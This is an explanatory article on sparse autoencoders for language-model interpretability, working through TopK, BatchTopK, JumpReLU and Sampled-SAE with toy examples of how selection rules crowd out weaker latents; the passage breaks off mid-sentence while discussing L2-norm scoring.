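# The activation lottery in top-k and batch-top-k sparse autoencoders

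## Sparse autoencoders and how they choose which latents stay active

Sparse autoencoders are networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. They describe each piece of text with a small number of active units, and in some designs the units with the highest scores stay active. The "activation lottery" is a suspected flaw in these designs, in which units that respond rarely but very strongly crowd out weaker units that carry more information. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*.

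### Why researchers take activations apart

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation vector, which is 768 numbers long in the small version of GPT-2. A single number in this vector often reflects several unrelated properties of the text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes that a model represents features, meaning properties of its input, as directions in the space of activation vectors, and that it can represent more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and most later work adopts this explanation.

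On this picture, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose vector might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A model may represent a vast number of features, but only a few are present on any one token. Interpreting the vector means recovering those features from the sum without a list of what they are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that principal component analysis and similar classical methods cannot do this, because they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions.

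### Encoder, selection and decoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a much longer list of candidate directions from the activations themselves. It has $n$ units called latents, with $n$ well above the length of the activation vector, and it tries to rebuild each vector from a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Their version works as follows, for an activation vector $x$:

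$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b), \qquad z = \text{TopK}(p), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one direction per latent. It subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the input, then takes the dot product of the result with each direction to get that latent's score $p_i$, called its pre-activation. A selection rule sets most of the scores to zero, and the resulting value for each latent is its activation $z_i$. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has a second direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation, sums the results and adds $b$ back to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues keep the decoder directions at length one, so a latent's activation is also the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

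Training adjusts all of these weights to shrink the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Researchers hope that a dictionary that reconstructs activations from a few latents will have found the features the model uses, with each latent capturing one feature. This loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful, so a latent may capture its feature badly or capture none.

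Earlier SAEs kept every latent with a positive score and added a penalty on the sum of the activations. That penalty shrinks all activations towards zero, including the useful ones, and the researcher has to tune its weight by trial to get a given number of active latents. The TopK rule needs no penalty because it keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents (the budget) directly. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the rule for image data, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models.

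Suppose the budget is $k = 2$ and, using invented numbers, the vector for "Canada" is exactly the sum of four features whose directions are at right angles to one another. The offset is zero, and a fifth latent detects nothing in the vector.

| Latent | Pre-activation | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|
| country | 5 | 5 |
| North America | 4 | 4 |
| noun | 2 | 0 |
| starts with C | 1 | 0 |
| French poetry | 0 | 0 |

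The decoder adds five units of "country" to four units of "North America". The reconstruction lacks the other two features, so the loss is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. Keeping "noun" and "starts with C" instead would give a loss of $5^2 + 4^2 = 41$. When directions do not overlap, keeping the largest scores gives the best reconstruction.

Overlap complicates this, because a strong feature then raises the scores of latents that should stay silent. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which the rule still picks the right latents. If $\mu$ is the largest overlap (dot product) between any two directions, and the $k$ features present have strengths from $z_1$ at the top down to $z_k$, selection is certain to be correct when

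$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}$$

With two features of strengths 5 and 4, the guarantee holds for overlaps up to 0.2, but with strengths 5 and 1 it holds only up to 0.05. A weak feature is therefore easier to miss when it is active alongside a strong one, even with a perfect dictionary.

### How often a latent fires and how strongly

A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active, and its strength is the size of its activation on those tokens. The two can vary independently, and much of the argument about the activation lottery depends on distinguishing them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations in which each feature has its own frequency and strength. Base frequencies range from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, while average strengths range only from 5 down to 4.

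Oozeer and colleagues sharpened the contrast with an artificial data set of 1,024 features, divided among the four combinations of rare or frequent and weak or strong. Rare features are present in 2% of samples and frequent ones in 20%. Strengths follow a bell curve around zero, with a spread of 1.0 for strong features and 0.2 for weak ones. The last column below gives frequency multiplied by average squared strength. Gao and colleagues use this quantity, the expected squared activation, as a rough measure of how much a latent matters to the reconstruction loss.

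| Kind of feature | Frequency | Spread of strength | Expected squared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and strong | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Rare and strong | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Frequent and weak | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Rare and weak | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0008 |

The frequent weak feature here is ten times as common as the rare strong one but matters less than half as much to the loss, because squaring turns a fivefold gap in strength into a twenty-five-fold gap. The strong feature has an even larger advantage on a single token, since TopK ranks latents by their scores on that token and ignores how often they fire elsewhere. These comparisons don't show which feature a person would rather know about.

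### Why frequency is scarce

The budget limits how often latents can fire, through an identity that holds for any SAE. Write $a_i(t) = 1$ if latent $i$ is active on token $t$ and 0 if not. Over $T$ tokens, the average number of active latents per token is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(t) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_i(t)\right) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i$$

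where $f_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$. The only step is to change the order of the two sums, counting by latent instead of by token. In one of the toy data sets in *Sparse but Wrong*, five features are each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two features on average.

TopK fixes the left-hand side at $k$, so the firing frequencies must add up to $k$, though the total can fall short if a token has fewer than $k$ positive scores. Gao and colleagues find that the $k$ largest scores are almost always positive. An SAE with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ has an average firing frequency of about one token in a thousand, whatever the text contains. Adding latents without raising $k$ lowers the average. *Llama Scope* (2024) shows that in SAEs trained on the model Llama-3.1-8B with $k$ fixed at 50, latents fired less often in the wider SAEs.

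So one latent can fire more only if others fire less. Gao and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small that becomes more active later in a text and fires on about 40% of tokens. It uses as much of the budget as 400 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens. The identity also caps their number. With a budget of 50, fewer than 500 latents can be dense, even if no other latent ever fires.

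### Latents that never win selection

A latent can miss the cut on one token with little effect, but it stops learning if it misses on every token. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If a latent's score is below the cut, a tiny change to its encoder direction leaves it below the cut and doesn't change the reconstruction, so the gradient is zero. Its decoder direction gets no gradient either, because the decoder multiplies that direction by an activation of zero. A latent that is never active is called dead, and the reconstruction loss alone provides no gradient to make it active again.

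Makhzani and Frey observed in 2013 that, when $k$ was small, their autoencoder assigned units to groups of training images in the first few passes over the data. Later passes selected and reinforced the same units, leaving the others unadjusted. To give every unit a fair chance of selection early on, they started with a larger $k$, for instance 100, and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) distinguish two kinds of dead latents: those whose score is negative on every input, and those whose score can be positive but is never among the $k$ largest.

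Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. They count a latent as dead during training once it has gone 10 million tokens without firing. They reduced the share to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE by making two changes. They started each latent with its encoder and decoder directions aligned, and they added an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

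$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad L_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $e$ is the error left by the main reconstruction, and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of that error from the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512. The weight $\alpha$ is small, usually 1/32, and the extra computation is about 10%. In the "Canada" example, the error consists of two units of "noun" and one of "starts with C". A dead latent that already points roughly towards "noun" now receives a gradient that turns it further in that direction, and its score may eventually be high enough to put it in the top two on some token.

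AuxK does not change the selection rule, and it does not help latents that fire rarely but are not dead. A latent that fires once every five million tokens counts as alive under the usual cut-off, so it learns only from the few tokens on which it is selected.

### How researchers measure the result

**Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)** is the average reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector. Good reconstruction does not guarantee useful latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of SAE tests, notes that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

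**Automated interpretability scoring** tests whether a latent has a describable meaning. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description, then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents encode a known concept, such as sentiment. The evaluator picks the latents whose activations differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a simple classifier on them alone, and reports its accuracy. The number of latents in the probe is also called $k$ in the literature, but it is unrelated to the budget.

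*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified a failure called **absorption**. In one SAE, a latent for "starts with S" fired on most such tokens but not on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" had come to include the "starts with S" direction. Pressure for sparsity rewards this because one active latent can then represent what would otherwise take two.

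Small differences on these tests can be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. From the spread, he calculated that a gap between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.016 in automated interpretability, 0.035 in sparse probing with one latent, or 0.012 in sparse probing with five latents.

### Two versions of the worry

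Oozeer and colleagues coined the term "activation lottery" and apply it to BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that pools the budget of active latents over a batch of tokens. In their account, latents with rare but extreme activations displace latents that fire steadily at moderate strength. They suspect that the steady latents are often more informative.

Other work describes the opposite pattern, in which some latents score high on almost every input and keep rare latents from being selected. Simon and colleagues write about TopK SAEs in which "the same features win every selection" and most of the dictionary never fires.

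Latents that fire often use more of the budget of $k$ active latents per token than latents that fire rarely. A latent that fires on 2% of tokens takes up, on average, 0.02 of a place in the budget, so it takes ten such latents to displace one that fires on 20%. A latent that fires on every token takes up a whole place, and $k$ of them would leave no room for any others.

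## BatchTopK: one budget shared by a whole batch

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, regardless of how much information the token carries. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) argued that this is too restrictive, and let all the tokens in a training batch share one budget of active latents. The average stays at $k$ per token, but a token with a lot of information can use more than $k$ and a simple one can use fewer.

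Later measurements support the idea that tokens differ in this way. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, which is roughly the number of independent ways the vectors at a given position vary. It rose steadily over the course of a text, so the last words of a long passage probably need more latents than the first few, which a fixed per-token budget cannot provide.

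### How the pooling works

An SAE processes tokens in batches during training. For a batch of $B$ tokens, BatchTopK puts the pre-activations of every latent on every token into a single list and keeps the $kB$ largest. If $p_{t,i}$ is the score of latent $i$ on token $t$, its activation is

$$z_{t,i} = \begin{cases} p_{t,i} & \text{if } p_{t,i} \text{ is among the } kB \text{ largest scores in the batch} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

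*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the same rule as choosing the $kB$ token-latent pairs with the largest total score. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens. With 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, the rule keeps 131,072 of about 50 million scores in each batch. It doesn't limit how many of these come from one token or one latent. The same rule appeared independently under the name Mutual Choice.

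The training loss is the squared reconstruction error over the whole batch, plus the AuxK loss for dead latents:

$$L = \lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $X$ holds the $B$ activation vectors and $\hat{X}$ their reconstructions. Apart from the term for dead latents, nothing in this loss depends on how often a latent fires. The firing frequencies still add up to $k$, so pooling doesn't enlarge the budget and only changes which latents get it.

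### Four tokens sharing four places

An invented example with four tokens, four latents and a budget of $k = 1$ shows how the two rules differ. TopK keeps one activation on each token, while BatchTopK keeps four across the batch. S1 and S2 have high scores on the third token only. M has a moderate score on every token, and R has a weaker score on the second token only.

| Token | S1 | S2 | M | R | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
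|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | M | M |
| t2 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | M | nothing |
| t3 | 9 | 8 | 3.1 | 0 | S1 | S1, S2, M |
| t4 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 | M | nothing |

The four largest scores in the batch are 9, 8, 3.1 and 3.0. Token t3 takes three of the four places, and t2 and t4 get none. M fires on three tokens under TopK but only two under BatchTopK, because it gains t3 and loses t2 and t4. Oozeer and colleagues call this kind of displacement the activation lottery. Both rules drop R, TopK because M scores higher on the same token and BatchTopK because R's score of 2.5 is below the four largest in the batch.

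If the decoder directions are at right angles, as in the "Canada" example, each discarded score adds its own square to the reconstruction error. TopK discards 2.5 on t2, and 8 and 3.1 on t3:

$$2.5^2 + 8^2 + 3.1^2 \approx 79.9$$

BatchTopK discards 2.8 and 2.5 on t2, and 2.9 on t4:

$$2.8^2 + 2.5^2 + 2.9^2 = 22.5$$

BatchTopK leaves less than a third of the error, even though it reconstructs nothing at all on half the tokens.

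### Crowding out lowers the squared error

This result does not depend on the numbers chosen. When the decoder directions are at right angles, and $S$ is the set of token–latent pairs that a rule keeps, the total error is

$$\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 = \sum_t \lVert x_t \rVert^2 - \sum_{(t,i) \in S} p_{t,i}^2$$

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on $S$, so the error is smallest when $S$ contains the largest scores, which are the ones BatchTopK selects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a single token, and summing over the tokens extends the result to a batch. BatchTopK could always choose the same set as TopK, so on the same scores its error is never larger than TopK's.

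The training objective therefore favours crowding out, at least under these conditions. Giving R a place on t2 by taking M's place on t1 would raise the error from 22.5 to 25.25. Minimising the same loss more thoroughly would not change the selection, so a researcher who would rather know about R than about S2 has to change the objective or constrain the selection in some other way.

The calculation so far treats the latents' directions as fixed, but training also moves them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Sparse but Wrong* that this can corrupt the winners. Their theorem covers a TopK SAE that has found the true features exactly, with directions at right angles, no biases, and the same direction for a latent's encoder and decoder. Suppose that latent $i$ sometimes fires while feature $j$ is present but latent $j$ misses the cut. Tilting latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an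 amount $\varepsilon$, then changes the expected loss at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

where $A$ is the event just described and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative, so tilting lowers the loss. The tilt does some harm on tokens where feature $j$ is absent, but that harm grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always pays.

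Token t2 is such a case under TopK, because M fires there and R does not. If M's direction takes on a third of R's direction (rescaled to length one), the combined error on t1, t2 and t4 falls from 6.25 to 3.95. R has then lost its place, and M no longer represents a single feature. Under BatchTopK, M does not fire on t2, so this batch does not push M's direction towards R's.

### Variation spread thinly over many directions

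The same preference for large scores has a further consequence when part of what matters is made up of many small components. Ma and colleagues worked this out for text in which a language model reasons step by step. They treat an activation vector from such text as the sum of a stable cue, such as the recurring word "wait", and the variation that comes from different wordings and different ways of dividing the problem into steps:

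$$h = a\,v_0 + b\sum_{j=1}^{m} \xi_j v_j, \qquad \xi_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1/m)$$

The cue has strength $a$ along a single direction $v_0$. The variation is spread over $m$ other directions, with its strength along each drawn at random from the same bell curve. Its energy, the sum of its squared strengths, has expected value $b^2$ for any $m$. All the directions are at right angles to each other, and the SAE's dictionary contains exactly these directions, so anything it fails to recover is due to the limited budget. The selection rule keeps the $k$ components with the largest absolute values.

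The cue is easy to keep. The probability that TopK misses it is at most

$$2m\,e^{-a^2 m / 2b^2}$$

With $m = 400$ directions and a cue whose energy equals that of all the variation together ($a = b$), this is $800\,e^{-200}$, which is zero for practical purposes. The variation fares much worse. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of its energy that TopK recovers is, on average, at most

$$\frac{k}{m}\bigl(2\ln(2m) + 2\bigr)$$

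This shrinks towards zero if $m$ grows and $k$ stays fixed. The bound is loose for moderate numbers. With $k = 20$ and $m = 400$ it allows 77%, but the actual share is about 28%. Twenty out of 400 is the largest 5%, which for a bell curve means the values more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. Their share of the energy is

$$2\,(1.96 \times 0.0584 + 0.025) \approx 0.28$$

where 0.0584 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.96 and 0.025 is the area beyond it on one side. Recovering half of the energy would take about 50 places. The cue carries as much energy as the whole of the variation and needs only one.

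Unlike the winner in the activation lottery, the winner here is a cue such as "wait", which is strong but also regular, recurring often in reasoning text. The loser is a pattern that no single latent represents. The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that variation is equally strong in every direction, which is unlikely in real data, and it covers only selection from a ready-made dictionary, not how an SAE would learn one. Ma and colleagues offer it as a motivation for their experiments.

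In those experiments they looked for latents that respond more strongly to reasoning text than to ordinary text, and took the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and data set. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into text that contained no reasoning. In the 14 main combinations, this was enough to raise the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents. For 248 of the remaining latents, they had the language model Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples, which were either passages without reasoning that activated the latent or paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 latents tracked reasoning itself.

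These results fit the theory, but Ma and colleagues did not compare SAEs with different selection rules or budgets, so they did not test the effect of the selection rule. Searching for latents that separate two kinds of text would tend to find ones that detect telltale words, whatever rule the SAE used.

### When directions overlap

The squared-error argument requires decoder directions at right angles. An SAE with more latents than the activation vector has dimensions cannot meet that requirement. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the resulting scores for a perfectly learned dictionary in which each latent reads along its own decoder direction $d_i$:

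$$p_i = s_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the true strength of feature $i$, and the sum is interference from the other features that are present.

Interference can reverse the result of the four-token example. Suppose that S2's feature is absent from t3 and that its direction has an overlap of 8/9 with S1's. The nine units of S1 then give S2 a score of 8 through interference alone. BatchTopK keeps the same four scores as before, but the decoder now adds eight units of a feature that is absent, which contributes 64 to the error. The total error is 86.5 under BatchTopK and 15.9 under TopK. An actual SAE could avoid much of this error, because its encoder directions can differ from its decoder directions and training can turn S2's encoder direction away from S1's. Still, when directions overlap, a large score no longer guarantees a large reduction in error.

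One remedy is to choose latents one at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds an SAE on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the latent with the highest score, subtracts its contribution from the input, and scores all the latents again on the remainder. On t3 it would pick S1 and subtract nine units of it. S2's score would then drop from 8 to 0, and the algorithm would pick M next. This is slower, because choosing $k$ latents takes $k$ passes in sequence.

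*Shaped SAEs* (2026) notes that choosing latents in sequence improves reconstruction of language-model activations but has not improved sparse probing or absorption. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs lowered their error by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

### One cut-off for every latent

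Under BatchTopK, whether a latent is active on a token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. That is awkward after training, when a researcher may want to examine a single sentence. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the pooled selection with a fixed threshold, equal to the smallest activation that survives in a batch, averaged over many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[\min\{z_{t,i} : z_{t,i} > 0\}\bigr]$$

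The smallest surviving activation in the four-token batch is 3.0. After training, the SAE keeps scores above $\theta$ and sets the rest to zero. Switching to this threshold seems to do little harm. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports no significant difference between a constant threshold and ordinary per-token TopK in SAEs trained with BatchTopK, at an average of 64 active latents.

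The threshold is the same for every latent, so latents whose scores tend to be small remain at a disadvantage. If $\theta$ is 3.0 and R never scores above 2.5, R will not fire on any text, even where it is the only latent with anything to detect. During training, the cut-off varies slightly between batches, so a latent that peaks just below the average cut-off can still fire in a batch with few strong scores. It can no longer do so once the threshold is fixed.

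An alternative is to give each latent a threshold of its own. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, did this with an activation function called JumpReLU, which leaves a latent's score unchanged if it is above that latent's threshold $\theta_i$ and sets it to zero otherwise. There is no fixed budget. The loss includes a charge of $\lambda$ for every active latent:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active latents})$$

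Ordinary gradients cannot train the thresholds, because moving one slightly has no effect unless some score lies exactly on it. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, however, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its rate of change:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid p_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\bigr)\, q_i(\theta_i)$$

$I_i$ is how much a firing right at the threshold reduces reconstruction error, and $q_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the latent's scores there. Training lowers the threshold if this reduction is more than $\lambda$ and raises it if it is less. In practice, this is estimated from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold.

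Separate thresholds do not automatically protect weak latents. If directions are at right angles and scores are accurate, a firing of strength $p$ reduces the squared error by $p^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty. The best threshold is then $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for every latent, so JumpReLU has a single cut-off too. In the four-token example, a $\lambda$ low enough to let R fire (below 6.25) also lets through every other score above zero, giving seven firings instead of four.

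The thresholds are useful when scores are noisy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a latent whose score is high when its feature is present, and low but often still positive when the feature is absent. The ideal threshold lies between the two groups of scores. Its position depends on how much interference the latent picks up, which will vary between latents. A weak latent with clean scores could have a low threshold while a noisier one has a high one, which BatchTopK does not allow.

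Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found some evidence for this in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 750 active latents per token, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE seemed to represent single features more cleanly than at lower budgets, while others seemed to mix several features. They suspect that the shared cut-off was too low for some latents and too high for others. With many active latents, JumpReLU SAEs did much better on sparse probing than BatchTopK SAEs, and their thresholds spread further apart as the number of active latents grew. With few active latents, the two designs behaved similarly. This is evidence against the shared cut-off being the cause of crowding out, because competition for places should be strongest when the budget is small.

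BatchTopK SAEs have a partial substitute for separate thresholds in the bias, a learned constant that the encoder adds to each latent's score. A bias of 1 would lift R's score on t2 from 2.5 to 3.5, past the cut-off, although the decoder would then write back one unit too many. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these biases vary much more widely in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU ones, and they think this is because training cannot adjust the BatchTopK cut-off directly. But a boost is still worthwhile only if it lowers the loss. In the four-token batch, boosting R would stop M from firing on t1 and raise the total error from 22.5 to 26.25.

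### Results on language models

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on a billion tokens of web text, cut into sequences of at most 128 tokens. The dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. The budget $k$ was 16, 32 or 64. They measured reconstruction error and how much worse the language model predicted the next token when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations.

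BatchTopK did better than TopK on both measures, for both models and at all three budgets. On GPT-2 Small, the advantage at $k = 32$ held for most dictionary sizes. The comparison with JumpReLU was mixed. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better on both measures. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error at every budget but did less damage to the model's predictions only at $k = 16$. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as nearly equivalent. A practical advantage of BatchTopK is that the researcher sets the average number of active latents directly, whereas JumpReLU requires finding a value of $\lambda$ that produces it.

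The gains over TopK are small. Lubana and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B for a different purpose, and measured their normalised reconstruction error on three kinds of text:

| Text | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| Web text | 0.144 | 0.139 |
| Code | 0.154 | 0.149 |

In practice, pooling cut the error by between 2% and 3.5%. The fall from 79.9 to 22.5 in the four-token example is much larger, probably because real batches rarely contain one token whose scores are far higher than all the others.

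However, the number of active latents does vary widely between tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found that some tokens used only one, while others used more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few latents were the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which they attribute to how little information it contains. More precisely, GPT-2 and Gemma process text from left to right, so this token's activation vector cannot depend on anything that follows and is the same in every text. A single latent can learn to reproduce it.

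This is evidence against the idea that the tokens with the strongest activations always use up the shared budget. A token takes one place for each of its latents that scores above the cut-off, no matter how far above. To crowd out other tokens, as t3 does in the example, a token has to activate several latents strongly at once.

It is easier to see which inputs gain from pooling when the inputs are images. *SAeUron* (2025) applies BatchTopK to an image-generating diffusion model, with $k = 32$ and 256 activation vectors per image. The average image therefore used 8,192 latents, but some images used far more or far fewer. Detailed patches received more latents than the background, and the centre of the image received more than most of the surroundings. This is roughly what Bussmann and colleagues hoped for, but the corners also received many latents, which is harder to explain by detail.

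None of these measurements shows whether the latents that gain places are easier to interpret than those that lose them. Bussmann and colleagues did not assess interpretability, but they expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are so similar. Karvonen and colleagues later ran eight tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other tests. The SAEs that did best on five of the eight tests combined BatchTopK with the Matryoshka loss, which trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. These SAEs reconstructed the input slightly less well than other designs. An SAE with a pooled budget can therefore have comparatively good latents, but the tests do not show whether those SAEs would have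 done better still with a different selection rule.

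## Sampled-SAE: the study that named the activation lottery

BatchTopK selects activations individually, so whether it keeps a latent's activation on a given token doesn't depend on how that latent behaves on the rest of the batch. In August 2025, Oozeer and colleagues proposed Sampled-SAE, which scores each latent over the whole batch, admits the highest-scoring latents to a candidate pool, and runs BatchTopK within that pool. They presented it as a remedy for the activation lottery and tested it on a small language model and on artificial data.

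### Who wins and who loses

Oozeer and colleagues describe a risk that, in BatchTopK, rare latents with extreme activations will displace frequent, moderate ones that are more informative. They do not report how often this happens. Counting activations could show whether the displacement occurs, but not whether the displaced latents are more informative. They list that question among their limitations, because they did not compare how interpretable the two kinds of latents are.

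In a summary published by Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, Oozeer and colleagues write that "a few very high-magnitude features" dominate the selection, leaving out the word "rare", which changes the claim. A few latents can dominate the budget only if they fire often. Filling half of a budget of 60 would take 30,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. But a handful of rare, strong latents can take places from others in a particular batch, as S1 and S2 did in the four-token example.

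### Choosing latents before choosing activations

For each batch of $B$ tokens, Sampled-SAE computes the pre-activation $p_{t,i}$ of every latent $i$ on every token $t$, as BatchTopK does. It then gives each latent a single score $s_i$ for the batch as a whole. The $k\ell$ latents with the highest scores form the pool $P$, where $\ell$ is a number that the researcher chooses. The last step is BatchTopK restricted to the pool:

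$$z_{t,i} = \begin{cases} p_{t,i} & \text{if } i \in P \text{ and } p_{t,i} \text{ is among the } kB \text{ largest scores in the pool} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a small $\ell$, all the tokens in a batch share a small pool of latents that are prominent across the batch. Increasing $\ell$ adds room for latents that matter on only a few tokens. When $\ell$ reaches $n/k$, the pool contains the whole dictionary and the method is identical to BatchTopK.

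Oozeer and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 latents and a budget of 60, so BatchTopK corresponds to an $\ell$ of about 1,092. They tried twelve values of $\ell$ from 1 to 100. Even the largest admits only 6,000 latents, or 9% of the dictionary, so their results provide little evidence about mild restrictions.

At $\ell = 1$, the pool contains $k$ latents, each with one score on each of the $B$ tokens. The total of $kB$ scores equals the budget, so the last step removes nothing. A pooled latent is active wherever its score is positive, however small, while a latent outside the pool is inactive even on tokens where it has the highest score. The SAE therefore has to represent every token in the batch using only the 60 latents in the pool.

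With a larger $\ell$, the $k\ell$ pooled latents share $kB$ activations. On average, each is active on

$$\frac{kB}{k\ell} = \frac{B}{\ell}$$

tokens, or a share $1/\ell$ of the batch, as long as the pool has enough positive scores to fill the budget. (This calculation also holds if the last step keeps the top $k$ on each token separately, which is how Oozeer and colleagues describe it in their conclusion.)

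| $\ell$ | Latents in the pool | Average share of the batch on which a pooled latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | up to 100% |
| 3 | 180 | 33% |
| 5 | 300 | 20% |
| 10 | 600 | 10% |
| 100 | 6,000 | 1% |
| 1,092 (BatchTopK) | 65,536 | 0.09% |

Oozeer and colleagues report that Sampled-SAE recovers denser latents than BatchTopK. Within a batch, the size of the pool causes this regardless of what the latents represent. At $\ell = 5$, the average pooled latent is active on 20% of the batch, twice the usual cut-off for a dense latent.

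Density over the whole data set also depends on how much the pool changes between batches. If the same 300 latents were admitted every time, their density would stay at 20% and the other 65,236 would never fire. If all latents were admitted equally often, the average density would fall back to 0.09%, the same as in BatchTopK. Under a score based on strength, the pool probably changes slowly, because a batch's 4,096 tokens are enough for a frequently firing latent to get nearly the same score each time.

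It is less clear what happens after training. The training settings for Sampled-SAE include a threshold like the one Bussmann and colleagues use for single sentences, estimated as a running average from step 1,000. Oozeer and colleagues also say the SAE chooses a new pool for every batch, without distinguishing training from evaluation.

If the pool still applies during evaluation, which latents can fire on a sentence depends on the other texts in the batch. A latent for spinal injuries might enter the pool in a batch of medical articles but not in a batch of computer code. If only the threshold applies, latents that the pool usually kept out during training can fire whenever their scores exceed it, and the average number of active latents may no longer be 60.

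### Which latents each score admits

Oozeer and colleagues tried four ways of scoring a latent over the batch. The main one is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{B} p_{t,i}^2}$$

To explain why this should help, they compare a latent that fires with strength 10 on 50% of tokens with one that fires with strength 100 on 5%. They say that the L2 norm prefers the first. It actually prefers the second, as the root-mean-square activations show (these are the norms divided by $\sqrt{B}$, which doesn't affect the ranking):

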